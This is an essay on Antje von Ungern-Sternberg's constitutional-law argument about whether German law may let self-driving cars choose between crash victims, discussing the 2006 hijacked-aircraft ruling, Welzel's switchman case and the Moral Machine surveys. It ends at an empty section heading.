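# Antje von Ungern-Sternberg on whether the law may let self-driving cars choose between victims

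## German law on killing some to save others, up to 2006

Whether the law may let a self-driving car choose between the victims of a crash is a question of both German constitutional law and ethics. Suppose a car can no longer stop before it reaches a group of people on the road. It will probably kill several of them if it stays on course, or one pedestrian if it swerves onto the pavement. A human driver would have a fraction of a second to react, but the people who write the car's crash algorithm, the part of the software that determines how it behaves when a collision is unavoidable, decide months or years earlier. The legal question is whether they, or the legislature, may decide in advance who is to die.

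Antje von Ungern-Sternberg has been professor of public law at Trier University since March 2017 and, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), worked as a research assistant at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from December 2006. She makes her argument in two texts, a handbook chapter, *Autonomous Driving* (2017), which her *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2025), or list of publications, dates to 2018, and an article in a Bonn law journal, *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019), "Death by algorithm?". She thinks the law may permit programming self-driving cars to choose between victims, within limits. To defend this view, she has to address a dispute among German criminal lawyers about a railway switchman and a 2006 German judgment on hijacked airliners. She partly criticises the judgment and partly distinguishes it from the case of self-driving cars.

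### Dignity, life and equality in the Basic Law

Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to respect and protect it. Article 2(2) guarantees the right to life, and Article 3 guarantees equality and forbids discrimination. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, which is why German police laws can allow an officer to shoot a hostage-taker dead as a last resort, but it may not limit dignity. A statute that permits killing is therefore unconstitutional if the killing also violates the victim's dignity.

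In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court briefly explained how the articles fit together. Every person has dignity, whatever their characteristics, health, achievements or social standing, and nobody can lose it. Every human life has the same value, however long it is likely to last.

To decide whether the state has violated someone's dignity, German courts use the object formula, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object or means. This is close to Kant's rule against using other people merely as means to one's own ends. The legal scholar Oliver Lepsius (2006), in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, quotes an older decision in which the Court held that it violates dignity to make an individual "the mere tool of the state". The formula is rather loose, since any administration treats people as objects in some sense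 when it taxes or registers them. The Court therefore asks whether the treatment calls into question a person's standing, as a matter of principle, as a subject with rights of their own, judging this in light of the particular conflict.

These articles impose two duties on the state. It must not kill people without constitutional justification, and it must protect them when somebody else threatens to kill them. The first duty is a prohibition, and a court can test a given act against it. The duty to protect is much less definite. Legislatures and governments have wide discretion over how they fulfil it, though they can be required to take a particular measure if nothing else would protect life effectively. The state can usually fulfil both duties at once, but not when the only way to save one group is to kill another.

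### Welzel's switchman

Criminal lawyers had argued about that conflict for half a century before it reached the Constitutional Court. In 1951 the criminal-law scholar Hans Welzel published a case that von Ungern-Sternberg retells. A goods wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station, where it threatens to kill many people. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three of the men working there. English-speaking readers will know this kind of case as the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 in an article on abortion.

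Welzel was thinking of doctors who had taken part in the "euthanasia" programme, the Nazi state's mass killing of sick and disabled people, and who argued after the war that by selecting some patients for death they had saved many others. He wanted the law to spare them punishment. *Dokumentation des Rechts und der Justiz in Westdeutschland* (1955), a hostile survey of West German justice in an East German law journal, reports that at least one court had already done so. In 1949, according to the survey, a court in Münster acquitted three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about a thousand people, because they had kept some patients off the lists. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls this background delicate and points to research on Welzel's own entanglement with National Socialism.

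Welzel argued that the switchman acted unlawfully but should be excused. Under German criminal law, courts decide whether an act was lawful and then, separately, whether the person who did it bears guilt. A police officer who shoots a hostage-taker within the terms of the police law acts lawfully. In an old philosophical example, two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that can carry only one of them, and one pushes the other into the sea. He acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse him and leave him unpunished, because the criminal law does not require anyone to sacrifice himself. Welzel's excuse was "supra-statutory" because he derived it from general principles, as no provision of the Criminal Code covered someone who kills strangers to save other strangers.

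Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that the law in such cases "shows understanding for a difficult personal decision" without approving of the killing. The law shows this understanding afterwards, to one person who had to act under terrible pressure, whereas a legislature that authorises the same killing beforehand makes it lawful.

Most German scholars have come to accept that a supra-statutory excuse exists, but they still disagree about whether the switchman can claim it. His defenders argue that he prevented a greater evil. The opposing view, which von Ungern-Sternberg takes to be probably the dominant one, accepts that argument only if those who die and those who survive were already in the same danger. The workmen on the siding were in no danger from the wagon until the switchman moved the switch, and German law does not oblige bystanders to give up their lives for others. The doctors have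 a stronger case under this test than the switchman in the example Welzel devised for them, if one believes their claim that the programme would otherwise have killed all the patients.

### The 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft

The shared-danger view seems to fit the case of a hijacked airliner on course for a full football stadium well. Passengers and spectators are all about to die, but the air force can still save the spectators by shooting the aircraft down. In January 2005 the German legislature went beyond excusing such an act and authorised it in the Aviation Security Act. It was reacting to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over the banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless the authorities let him make a telephone call to the United States. He landed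 after they allowed the call.

Section 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to attack an aircraft only as a last resort. They first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. If those measures also failed, they could attack it only if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and no other means would avert the danger. The order had to come from the Minister of Defence or the minister's deputy within the government.

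Six people lodged a constitutional complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), lists them as four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain. Lepsius names Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the German parliament, as the man who started the case. The complainants could sue before any hijacking took place because they flew often and could not reasonably be expected to sue afterwards.

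The Court began by noting that shooting down a hijacked plane kills practically everyone on board and so interferes with their right to life. It held that nothing could justify this for the passengers and crew, who are trapped and can influence neither the hijackers nor the fighter pilot. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and the Court reasoned that the state does the same when it fires, because it kills them as a means of saving others. The state disposes of their lives unilaterally, although they are themselves victims who need its protection, and so denies them the value that every human being has for his or her own sake.

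The word "means" is open to dispute here, because the rescue depends on destroying the aircraft, not on killing the passengers, and would work just as well if the cabin were empty. Much of the argument's force comes instead from the passengers' helplessness and from the fact that the state attacks people it ought to defend. The Court found a breach of the right to life, read in the light of dignity, rather than a free-standing breach of Article 1(1). In *Comment*, Manuel Ladiges (2007) insists on this connection between life and dignity, against Lepsius, who thought the judges had all but abandoned it.

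The Court rejected several arguments for the provision. One was that anyone who boards an aircraft knows the law and so consents to the risk that the air force may shoot it down. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers were doomed anyway and would lose a few minutes of life at most. The Court replied that life and dignity enjoy the same protection however little time a person has left, though this does not wholly convince von Ungern-Sternberg. It added that nobody on the ground could reliably know that rescue had become impossible. The Court was harshest about the argument that people inside an aircraft that has become a weapon are part of the weapon. In its view, anyone who argues this has openly stopped regarding the victims as human beings.

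The Court left open whether the Basic Law contains a duty to die for the community. Any such duty could apply only to attacks that aim to destroy the state and its legal order, whereas section 14(3) was much broader and covered attacks by ordinary criminals and mentally disturbed people as well as terrorists.

The argument from the duty to protect is harder to dismiss, since the people in the stadium also have a right to life. The Court conceded that the state must protect them and that its choice of means can narrow to one. But the state may use only constitutional means, and the passengers have the same claim to protection as the people on the ground. If the state shot down the plane, it would deny the passengers that protection and kill them itself. The prohibition on killing therefore prevails over the duty to protect, regardless of how many people the shot would save.

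Uncertainty about the facts was a secondary reason for the Court's decision. Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, told the Court that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, that the hijackers' aims generally remain speculative to the end, and that the minister might therefore give the order too early. A cabin crew organisation said that errors can occur whenever messages pass from the cabin to the cockpit and from there to the ground, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The judges found all this plausible. They wrote that deliberately killing innocent people under a statute was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist", and the word "especially" suggests that they would have rejected the provision even with better information. Their reply about the passengers' remaining lifespan supports this reading, because it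 applies even if everyone on board is certain to die.

### Attackers, soldiers and the minister's own guilt

The dignity objection does not apply if only the attackers are on board. A person who sets out to crash an aircraft into other people acts by his own decision, and the state treats him as a subject by holding him responsible for the consequences. He can also stop the attack at any time by turning away or landing. If the authorities misread his intentions, the warnings give him a chance to correct them, and he is responsible for any doubt that remains. The Court added that the state must consider the people below, and it noted evidence that the forces should not shoot where falling debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. The dignity question does not arise for an unmanned aircraft.

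The Court nevertheless declared section 14(3) void as a whole because the federal legislature had no competence to enact it, a reason unrelated to dignity. Article 35 of the Basic Law allows the armed forces to help the federal states in natural disasters and grave accidents, and the judges accepted that an impending crash could count as a grave accident. But the forces are then helping with police work, so, as the Court's summary explains, they may bring only the kind of equipment that the police have, not specifically military weapons. The Act had a further defect for emergencies that affect more than one federal state. The constitution requires the whole Federal Government to decide on those, but under the Act a single minister would usually have decided because hijackings unfold so fast.

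Ladiges pointed out that the police had no suitable weapons and the air force had no authority, so Germany could not then lawfully shoot down even an aircraft carrying only terrorists. He feared that hijackers now had a reason to take innocent passengers along. He also noted that the Court had limited its finding to operations outside war. It is hard to see how dignity can be inviolable if the state may kill innocent people in wartime, but he doubted that the country could defend itself if such killing were forbidden.

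The Court expressly declined to decide how the criminal law should judge a minister who gives the order regardless, or a pilot who obeys. It ruled only that a legislature may not declare such a killing lawful in advance, which leaves room for an excuse of Welzel's kind. On the shared-danger view, the minister would even have a better case than the switchman, since the passengers were in mortal danger before anyone fired. *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a post on the American legal blog Dorf on Law, defended the ruling on the ground that an official who makes such a decision should have to confront her own conscience and face the consequences, without a statute to point to.

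## The 2017 chapter on whether a machine may choose, and whom it may not single out

Welzel's excuse for his switchman applies only after the event. In her 2017 chapter, von Ungern-Sternberg argues that self-driving cars raise a different question, because the people who write a crash algorithm have time to think, nobody is yet in danger, and their rule will govern every crash of the same kind. A legislature can therefore set the rule in advance, and she thinks it should, rather than leave it to manufacturers or car owners. Parliament answers to voters, can weigh the interests of different road users against those of manufacturers and insurers, and can publish a rule that all road users can take into account. States could also agree on common rules under the international conventions on road traffic.

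She does not expect real crashes to look like the thought experiments. A crash algorithm works with probabilities, such as a 75 per cent chance of injuring a pedestrian and a 60 per cent chance of killing him. Programmers will also more often have to decide whether the car should hit a large vehicle or a small one. She concentrates on dilemmas because the legal problem is clearest there.

Deciding beforehand also raises a legal problem. The Constitutional Court struck down a rule, written in advance, that allowed hijacked aircraft to be shot down. So von Ungern-Sternberg first has to show that the law may contain rules of this kind at all.

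### "Death by algorithm"

The main objection comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites two lawyers who oppose such weapons on grounds of human dignity, the German Robin Geiss and the South African Christof Heyns, who was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Geiss (2015), in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, held that a human must always make the final decision over life and death. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, gave the reasons at length and used the phrase "death by algorithm", which is also the title of von Ungern-Sternberg's 2019 article.

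Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to the zeros and ones of digital code. Its victims cannot appeal to their attacker's humanity, or even hope for it, because the attacker is a machine. Its developers decide to kill people on the basis of hypothetical scenarios. He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which is widely thought to violate the right to life because the legislature condemns defendants before any judge has considered their cases. His objection would hold even if the machines aimed better than soldiers do.

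Applied to cars, the argument is that a crash algorithm turns people into items in a calculation, and that a law permitting this accepts that some lives are worth more than others. If that is right, the state would have to ban such algorithms altogether.

Heyns did not go that far. He called the case of a car that might swerve into one pedestrian to avoid a group "very different", since engineers design cars to avoid harm and weapons to inflict it. But his objection to deciding deaths in advance does not depend on the machine's purpose, and it applies fairly well to the car. A better reply is that the alternatives differ. An army can leave the decision to a soldier or hold its fire. When a car can no longer stop, nobody has time to deliberate, and even if it just brakes and keeps straight on, its programmers chose that response. The appeal to dignity is contested even for weapons, and Sharkey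 (2018) lists several critics.

Von Ungern-Sternberg instead points out that the law already distributes risks of death in advance, and that nobody regards this as a violation of dignity. Vaccination is lawful and sometimes compulsory, although it very occasionally kills someone. Statutes and medical guidelines allocate donor organs by criteria such as medical need, the prospect of success and time on the waiting list, and some patients die waiting. During the Vietnam War the United States drew lots to decide which men to draft. In each case a society accepts that some people will die in pursuit of an important aim. She argues that this does not degrade them so long as the risks are distributed fairly. A society that wants self-driving cars in order to have far fewer road deaths must likewise have rules for the crashes that remain.

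None of her three examples involves killing a particular person who would otherwise have been safe, as a car does when it swerves onto the pavement and hits someone. With vaccination, nobody can tell whom the injection will harm, and most people who run the risk also gain protection from it. A patient who waits in vain for a kidney dies of his illness, so the state has failed to save him but has not killed him. The draft comes closer, because the state forces particular men into mortal danger for the sake of others, but the enemy kills them. The German Court had also expressly confined its 2006 ruling to operations outside war. It doesn't help much that nobody knows who the victim will be when the programmers write the code, because nobody knew who the passengers would be when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act either.

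In 2019 von Ungern-Sternberg left out vaccination and added the example of a police officer who shoots a hostage-taker. A statute does permit the officer to kill an identifiable person directly, but the hostage-taker, like the hijackers, is responsible for the danger, and a pedestrian on the pavement is not. She also observed that society decided long ago to permit road traffic despite its dangers, and that this must apply all the more to cars that make the roads safer. This is a good reason to allow self-driving cars, but it doesn't settle whom they may hit.

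Still, the examples support the narrower claim that dignity does not forbid the state to lay down in advance who bears a deadly risk, and that is all she needs at this stage. She argues in 2019 that if the state may make such decisions at all, writing down the criteria cannot in itself be degrading, and that a written rule has the advantage of letting the legislature exclude degrading criteria. The objection to algorithms as such then becomes a dispute about their criteria. She names equality, responsibility and need as recognised grounds for assigning risks.

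### The ban on choosing by personal traits

If a car will kill one of two people whatever it does, it could be programmed to choose between them by personal traits. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines that feminists might want it to spare women, racists might want it to spare white people, and utilitarians might want it to spare those they consider useful. She rejects all such settings because every human life has equal value.

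She derives this principle from human dignity and, separately, from the guarantees of equality and non-discrimination. The second derivation matters for countries whose constitutions do not mention dignity. Her support from outside Germany is uneven. She notes that international law treats some of the relevant norms as peremptory, meaning that no state may set them aside, but the norms she lists include the ban on racial discrimination and not one on age discrimination. She also cites the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose members promise not to discriminate by age, among other things. This shows that the principle is widely shared, but the code is not law.

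Race, religion and sex are easy to rule out as grounds for choosing a victim. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes in 2019 that, after National Socialism, a German lawyer need not give any further reason for excluding them. Age is harder to rule out, because the law constantly uses it and many people feel that a car should spare the child.

Her 2019 article deals with this by asking what age stands for in each case. A minimum voting age concerns the maturity needed to vote, and a life insurer charges older customers more because it is statistically more likely to have to pay out. Neither treats anyone's life as worth less. A car that spared the young because they have more years ahead of them would, because it would make the strength of a person's right to life depend on their life expectancy. She points out that an 18-year-old voter will live with the results of an election for much longer than an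 88-year-old, yet each has one vote. German courts take the same view of killing. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that killing an old person is no lesser crime than killing a young one, and the Constitutional Court refused in 2006 to discount the lives of airline passengers who had only minutes left.

Someone who wants to spare children could reply that age is unlike race, because everyone who is old was once young. A rule that favours children would protect each of us at one stage of life and expose us at another, without marking out a permanent class of inferior people. The voting example does not really answer this objection, since society can give everyone a vote but the car cannot save everyone. Under German law, the criminal cases provide an answer, because the courts compare the victims as they are when they die and do not ask how much life each has already had.

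The ban applies to programming and does not settle how a court should judge a human driver who swerves to avoid a child and kills an adult on the pavement. Scholars disagree about whether to excuse him, as they do about the switchman. Even if the driver is excused, programmers cannot claim the same excuse, because they choose their criteria deliberately, without time pressure or emotional strain.

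The Basic Law binds the state, but car companies write the code. In 2017 she addresses this problem through the state's duty to protect. She argues that human rights law requires at least some protection, however wide the state's discretion, particularly if the violation is grave and the state could easily prevent it. Both conditions hold here, so the state must outlaw crash algorithms that select victims by personal traits. On this reasoning, until the legislature does so, a manufacturer that uses such an algorithm has not obviously broken any rule.

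By 2019 her position is stronger. She now relies on *Drittwirkung*, the effect of a fundamental right between private parties, and concludes that human dignity makes it unlawful to program a car to choose between victims by personal traits, whether or not parliament has passed a statute. She cites several commentaries on the Basic Law to support giving dignity this effect, and notes that one takes a more qualified view. She still wants legislation, partly because it is unsettled whether the people who program or use such cars commit a crime when someone dies.

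### Random selection

Von Ungern-Sternberg concludes in 2017 that, since the car may not consider who the two people are, it must use a random generator to choose between them. Each then bears the same risk of death, and neither can complain that somebody valued the other more. A computer would also randomise better than the organisers of the American draft lottery, who apparently mixed the capsules so badly that the results were not truly random. She admits that leaving the choice to chance does not make the situation less tragic.

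The words "has to" are too strong, because a ban on using personal traits still leaves other criteria. For example, the manufacturer could have the car brake and stay in its lane, which doesn't depend on anyone's age or sex either. Later in the chapter she herself allows rules based on the number of victims, their conduct or their position on the road. In 2019 she lists random selection among several criteria that the constitution permits but does not require, which fits her premises better.

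Random selection also has a problem that she does not discuss here. In half of all cases, it would turn the car away from the person in its path and towards somebody who was in no danger. The German lawyers who would not excuse the switchman object to exactly that, and making the choice at random would hardly answer their objection.

### The Moral Machine

Many people appear to reject the idea that a car should ignore age. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). In June 2016 they put a game online in which a self-driving car was bound to kill one of two groups of one to five members, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios came in sets of thirteen and varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or unfit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians,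 people crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

For each factor, they calculated how much more often users spared one side than the other, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The difference in probability for age was 0.49, so users spared the younger characters roughly three times out of four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere.

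These figures are limited because the visitors were self-selected, and the researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. The scenarios were also based on the assumption that the car could recognise everyone correctly and predict with certainty who would die.

Von Ungern-Sternberg misreports the study when she writes in 2019 that the majority for saving children led its organisers to conclude that this preference should be followed. Awad and colleagues noted that their results clashed with the view of an ethics commission appointed by the German government, which had rejected all distinctions by personal features in 2017. They then wrote that policymakers need not go along with public opinion on the point. They did warn, as a practical matter, that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a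 strong backlash when a car kills a child in a crash where it had to choose between victims. She may have been misled by another passage, where they call the preference for the young a possible "building block" for machine ethics, but there too they say that policymakers may not endorse it. The mistake does not affect her legal argument, since she thinks no majority could justify setting cars to favour children.

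The majority is also probably less firm than it looks. The game forced users to choose between the groups, so nobody could say that age should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and offered some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but among those offered the third option, 97.9 per cent took it. About 80 per cent wanted the car to treat children and old people equally.

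The Moral Machine's researchers objected, in a reply published alongside, that the wording had favoured the third option, because only the first two spoke of killing somebody. After the game, 585,531 of their users had also adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preference for the young remained strong, but the preference for people of high status disappeared, so users apparently did not endorse a bias they had shown in the game. This test is not neutral either, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers. The public therefore seems to agree with von Ungern-Sternberg on sex and social status when given the chance to say so, but on age the answer depends on how people are asked.

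### Passengers

Often one of the two people at risk will be in the car. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a car about to enter a tunnel with a pedestrian in its way. It can either hit the pedestrian or drive into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. The example raises the question of whether the manufacturer may program the car to protect the passenger.

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Participants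 wanted other people to drive cars that minimised casualties, but most did not want the government to require such cars. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without that regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if regulation puts people off self-driving cars that are safer overall, the delay in adopting them may cause more deaths than the rule prevents. They added that the public debate was only just beginning and these attitudes might not last.

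The surveys bear less directly on the tunnel case than von Ungern-Sternberg's use of them suggests. She cites them to show that people approve of "altruistic" cars, but approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. When it would save only one, the average approval rate was 23 per cent. The surveys also did not cover the rule she proposes for choosing between one life and another, which would give the passenger an even chance of surviving. People might accept a car that followed this rule more readily than one that always drives into the wall.

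Philipp Weber made the legal case for protecting passengers in a German traffic law journal in 2016. He argued that people must be free to choose their own survival, and that nobody should be forced to ride in a car that sacrifices them. His argument draws on the excuse for the shipwrecked sailor, which von Ungern-Sternberg accepts for a person who acts in the emergency. But she replies that the passenger of a self-driving car does not act, because the car both drives and makes the decision in a crash. Like someone on a train or an aircraft, he has no influence over how an accident unfolds.

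This shows why the passenger cannot claim the sailor's excuse, but not that the state may impose a rule that sometimes kills him. If manufacturers were allowed to sell cars with adjustable settings, he could choose in advance, so the comparison with a train holds only once the state has taken that choice away. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the principle of equal worth, under which a passenger's life counts for no more than a pedestrian's, even if favouring passengers would improve sales or reward them for using a safer kind of car.

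Her rejection of a passenger-first rule is also open to doubt. Being inside the car is not a personal trait, since most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, and she does allow rules that assign risk by position on the road. A possible answer is that a passenger-first rule benefits those who ride in the car and shifts the danger to everyone outside, including people who cannot afford one. She comes close to this argument when she writes that society will accept self-driving cars only if fair rules govern their crashes.

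Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the market will not produce fair rules. She follows Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who had argued for mandatory ethics settings because no manufacturer has a reason to offer an altruistic car, and no customer has a reason to buy one, unless competitors and other road users are bound by the same rule. Insurers want to keep their own payments low, so they may prefer a setting that causes more damage overall, or one that steers towards cheaper cars and thus towards poorer drivers.

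In 2019 she adds that these less dramatic cases matter far more in practice, and that the law on them is less clear. The principle of equal worth settles a conflict between two lives, but not how much injury to a cyclist, or damage to someone else's car, a manufacturer may accept to spare its own customer a broken arm. She leaves that question to legislation.

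## The 2019 article on counting victims and predicting injuries

The principle of equal worth rules out preferring one person to another, but how it applies when the number of victims differs is not obvious. In her 2019 article, von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a car heading for four people crossing the road. It will probably kill all four unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it will very probably kill one person walking there. She asks whether the car may swerve as the lesser evil, and calls this a particularly difficult question.

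Most German lawyers would say no. In her summary of their debate, counting and weighing victims is "taboo". The Constitutional Court and the criminal lawyers who would not excuse the switchman hold that, in case of doubt, one must let events take their course. Liane Wörner explains the criminal law in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0", 2019). The Criminal Code lets a person damage one interest to save another only if the second substantially outweighs the first, and on the prevailing view fifty lives do not outweigh three. A switchman who leaves the switch alone therefore acts lawfully, even if he foresees the deaths on the train. Wörner treats a car's programmer like the switchman, except that the programmer is not acting in an emergency and so cannot claim the excuse.

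English-speaking philosophers are more willing to count victims. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson both thought it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. But neither would let a surgeon kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs, so the death toll alone cannot justify turning the trolley. In 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg suggested that victims may be counted only among people already in imminent danger of death. This limit excludes the healthy man, but it also seems to exclude the pedestrian on the pavement, unless the law treats everyone within reach of the car as already in danger. She thinks a legislature may define the danger that widely.

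### Whether the Court counted too

Von Ungern-Sternberg has two objections to the taboo as such. One is that letting events take their course is also a decision, and the people who then die bear its consequences. Modern societies do not usually let fate guide them, and they use policy and technology to overcome misfortunes that people once had to accept.

This objection works better for cars than for the switchman. He can choose not to act, but somebody has to write the instruction that keeps the car in its lane. He also did not set the wagon rolling, whereas the manufacturer's own car kills people whichever way it goes. Some criminal lawyers infer that the programmer faces two colliding duties not to kill, which Wörner denies. Even if they are right, only the instruction to swerve puts a new person in danger. The objection therefore shows that staying in lane needs a justification, but it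 may still be easier to justify than swerving.

She also objects that the Court may have counted victims itself. It forbade the state to kill a planeload of passengers, but the police may still shoot a hostage-taker, who is typically alone or one of a few. She adds that such a shot can kill someone too ill to be held criminally responsible, and can harm bystanders.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave a different reason, that the attackers are responsible for what they set in motion, however many of them there are. If the judges had been counting victims, they would probably have found no violation of the passengers' right to life, since a stadium holds far more people than an airliner. Her remark about guilt does point to a weakness in the Court's reasoning. The Court relied on the attackers' "self-determined conduct", although it had noted that the provision also covered mentally unstable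 people. But numbers do not explain that case either, because the police may shoot one mentally unstable attacker to save one hostage.

### Why a counting rule might differ from shooting down an aircraft

Even if the taboo on counting victims holds for aircraft, von Ungern-Sternberg thinks a crash algorithm may count them. She argues that a law on crash algorithms distributes the risks of self-driving cars to protect as many lives as possible, which is one way for the state to fulfil its duty to protect. Unlike the Aviation Security Act, which authorised the state to kill, such a law does not, in her view, interfere directly with the right to life.

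She also sees no violation of dignity. Aiming for fewer deaths is compatible with everyone's equal right to life. The rule does not favour any class of people, since it is a matter of chance whether someone is in the larger or smaller group when the car fails to stop.

She adds that the law counts victims in other areas. Courts punish killing several people more severely than killing one. Doctors in a disaster try to save as many patients as they can. Under the law of war, whether an attack is legal depends partly on how many civilians it is likely to kill.

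The comparison with sentencing is weak, because a heavier sentence for killing five people does not imply that anyone may kill one to save five. The law of war lets armies cause the deaths of innocent people, but armies must weigh those deaths against military advantage, not against other lives. Disaster medicine is the closest comparison of the three, although a doctor who treats the patients with the best chances does not injure the others.

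The Court had also already answered the argument from the state's duty to protect. The state may use only constitutional means to fulfil that duty, and the passengers had a claim to protection too. The person on the pavement has the same claim, and his case is even stronger because he was safe until the car turned, whereas the passengers were probably about to die anyway.

Von Ungern-Sternberg's criticism of the ruling doesn't help her here. In 2017 she wrote that the Court may have been cautious about judging terrorist threats, and that dignity is a less convincing reason to forbid minimising deaths if one group can't be saved. The second point is reasonable for the passengers, but it doesn't apply to the pedestrian, who can be saved.

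Her best remaining argument is that no official kills anybody. A private company's car gets into an accident, and the statute only governs how the car limits the harm. This is a real difference from a minister ordering a pilot to fire, but it matters less if the statute requires every manufacturer to make its cars swerve, since a state command then causes the pedestrian's death. Counting victims is easier to defend if both groups are in the car's path and it can avoid only one of them. Even lawyers who would convict the switchman could then accept the smaller number of deaths, because everyone was already in danger.

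She concluded in 2017 that the state "may (but need not)" prescribe a rule that minimises deaths. It need not because the duty to protect life creates few specific obligations and generally leaves the means to the state. She also found it hard to imagine a car having to choose between one death and a hundred, where the difference would be large enough to clearly justify counting victims. This second reason is weaker, since a self-driving lorry heading for a full coach would present a fairly similar choice. On her view, a country could equally well require its cars to brake and stay in lane.

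### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The argument from a fair distribution of risk has a philosophical version, meant to persuade people who think some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discuss programming cars to minimise the number and severity of injuries. As von Ungern-Sternberg presents their argument, a moral rule has to respect the interests of everyone it affects, and one must judge it at the time people adopt it. At that time nobody knows who will be on the road and who on the pavement. A rule that minimises deaths lowers each person's chance of dying in traffic, so it serves everyone's interests, including those of the person the car later kills.

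In 2017 she agreed that a decision taken in advance may deserve a different judgement from one taken in an emergency, but wrote that this "does not in itself help to overcome strict deontological rules", such as the ban on torture, which hold whatever the consequences. In 2019 she uses the same argument to support counting victims, without repeating or answering her doubt.

The doubt was a good one, because the argument would also have justified shooting down hijacked aircraft. Before any hijacking, someone who sometimes flies but more often works in a tall building is less likely to die if the air force may fire. The Court did not think that the passengers' general interest in such a rule, or their supposed consent to it, gave the state a right to kill them. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, by Hübner and White, criticises deriving a rule of minimising harm from what everyone would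 agree to. They argue that this misses the moral difference between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not.

The government's Ethics Commission took up the argument in its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired the Commission, and Nida-Rümelin had spoken to its members about dilemma situations. The report distinguishes cars from the aircraft case because the victims are still unknown when the programmers write the rule. It concludes that minimising the number of victims could be compatible with dignity if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it harms a few.

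They then refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, since nobody has a duty to die for others. If several people are already in imminent danger, they thought it reasonable to demand the course in which the fewest people die, but they could not agree on this and recommended further study. In their ninth rule, they add that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which seems to protect a pedestrian on the pavement.

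Von Ungern-Sternberg called these findings "rather cryptic" in 2017. In the 2019 article she mentions the disagreement but quotes only the sentence that permits minimising deaths if everyone's risk falls equally. She does not ask whether a counting rule would meet that condition.

An invented example shows what it requires. In a town of 1,000 people, a car faces a crash like hers, with four people on the road and one on the pavement. Every resident is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. If the car stays on course, it kills four of the 1,000, so each resident's risk is 0.4 per cent. If it swerves, it kills one, so everyone's risk falls by the same amount, to 0.1 per cent.

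Now suppose that 200 residents always walk alone and the other 800 always walk in groups. If the car stays on course, all four victims come from the 800, who each face a risk of 0.5 per cent, while the lone walkers face none. If it swerves, the lone walkers each face a risk of 0.5 per cent and the 800 face none. Swerving still lowers the average risk in the town from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent, but the lone walkers bear all of that risk and gain nothing.

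Real habits lie somewhere in between. A person gains from the rule if he is more likely to be one of the four than to be the one. This is probably true of many people, though to different degrees. Taken literally, the Commission's condition is not met once habits differ. Vaccination would not meet it either, since diseases threaten some people more than others. It would be more sensible to require that everyone's risk fall at least a little, but someone who usually rides a motorcycle might not gain at all. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a more extreme possibility, in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. A rule that considers only the number of people can thus still disadvantage a recognisable group, which weakens her claim that group size is a matter of chance.

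### Forecasting injuries by age and sex

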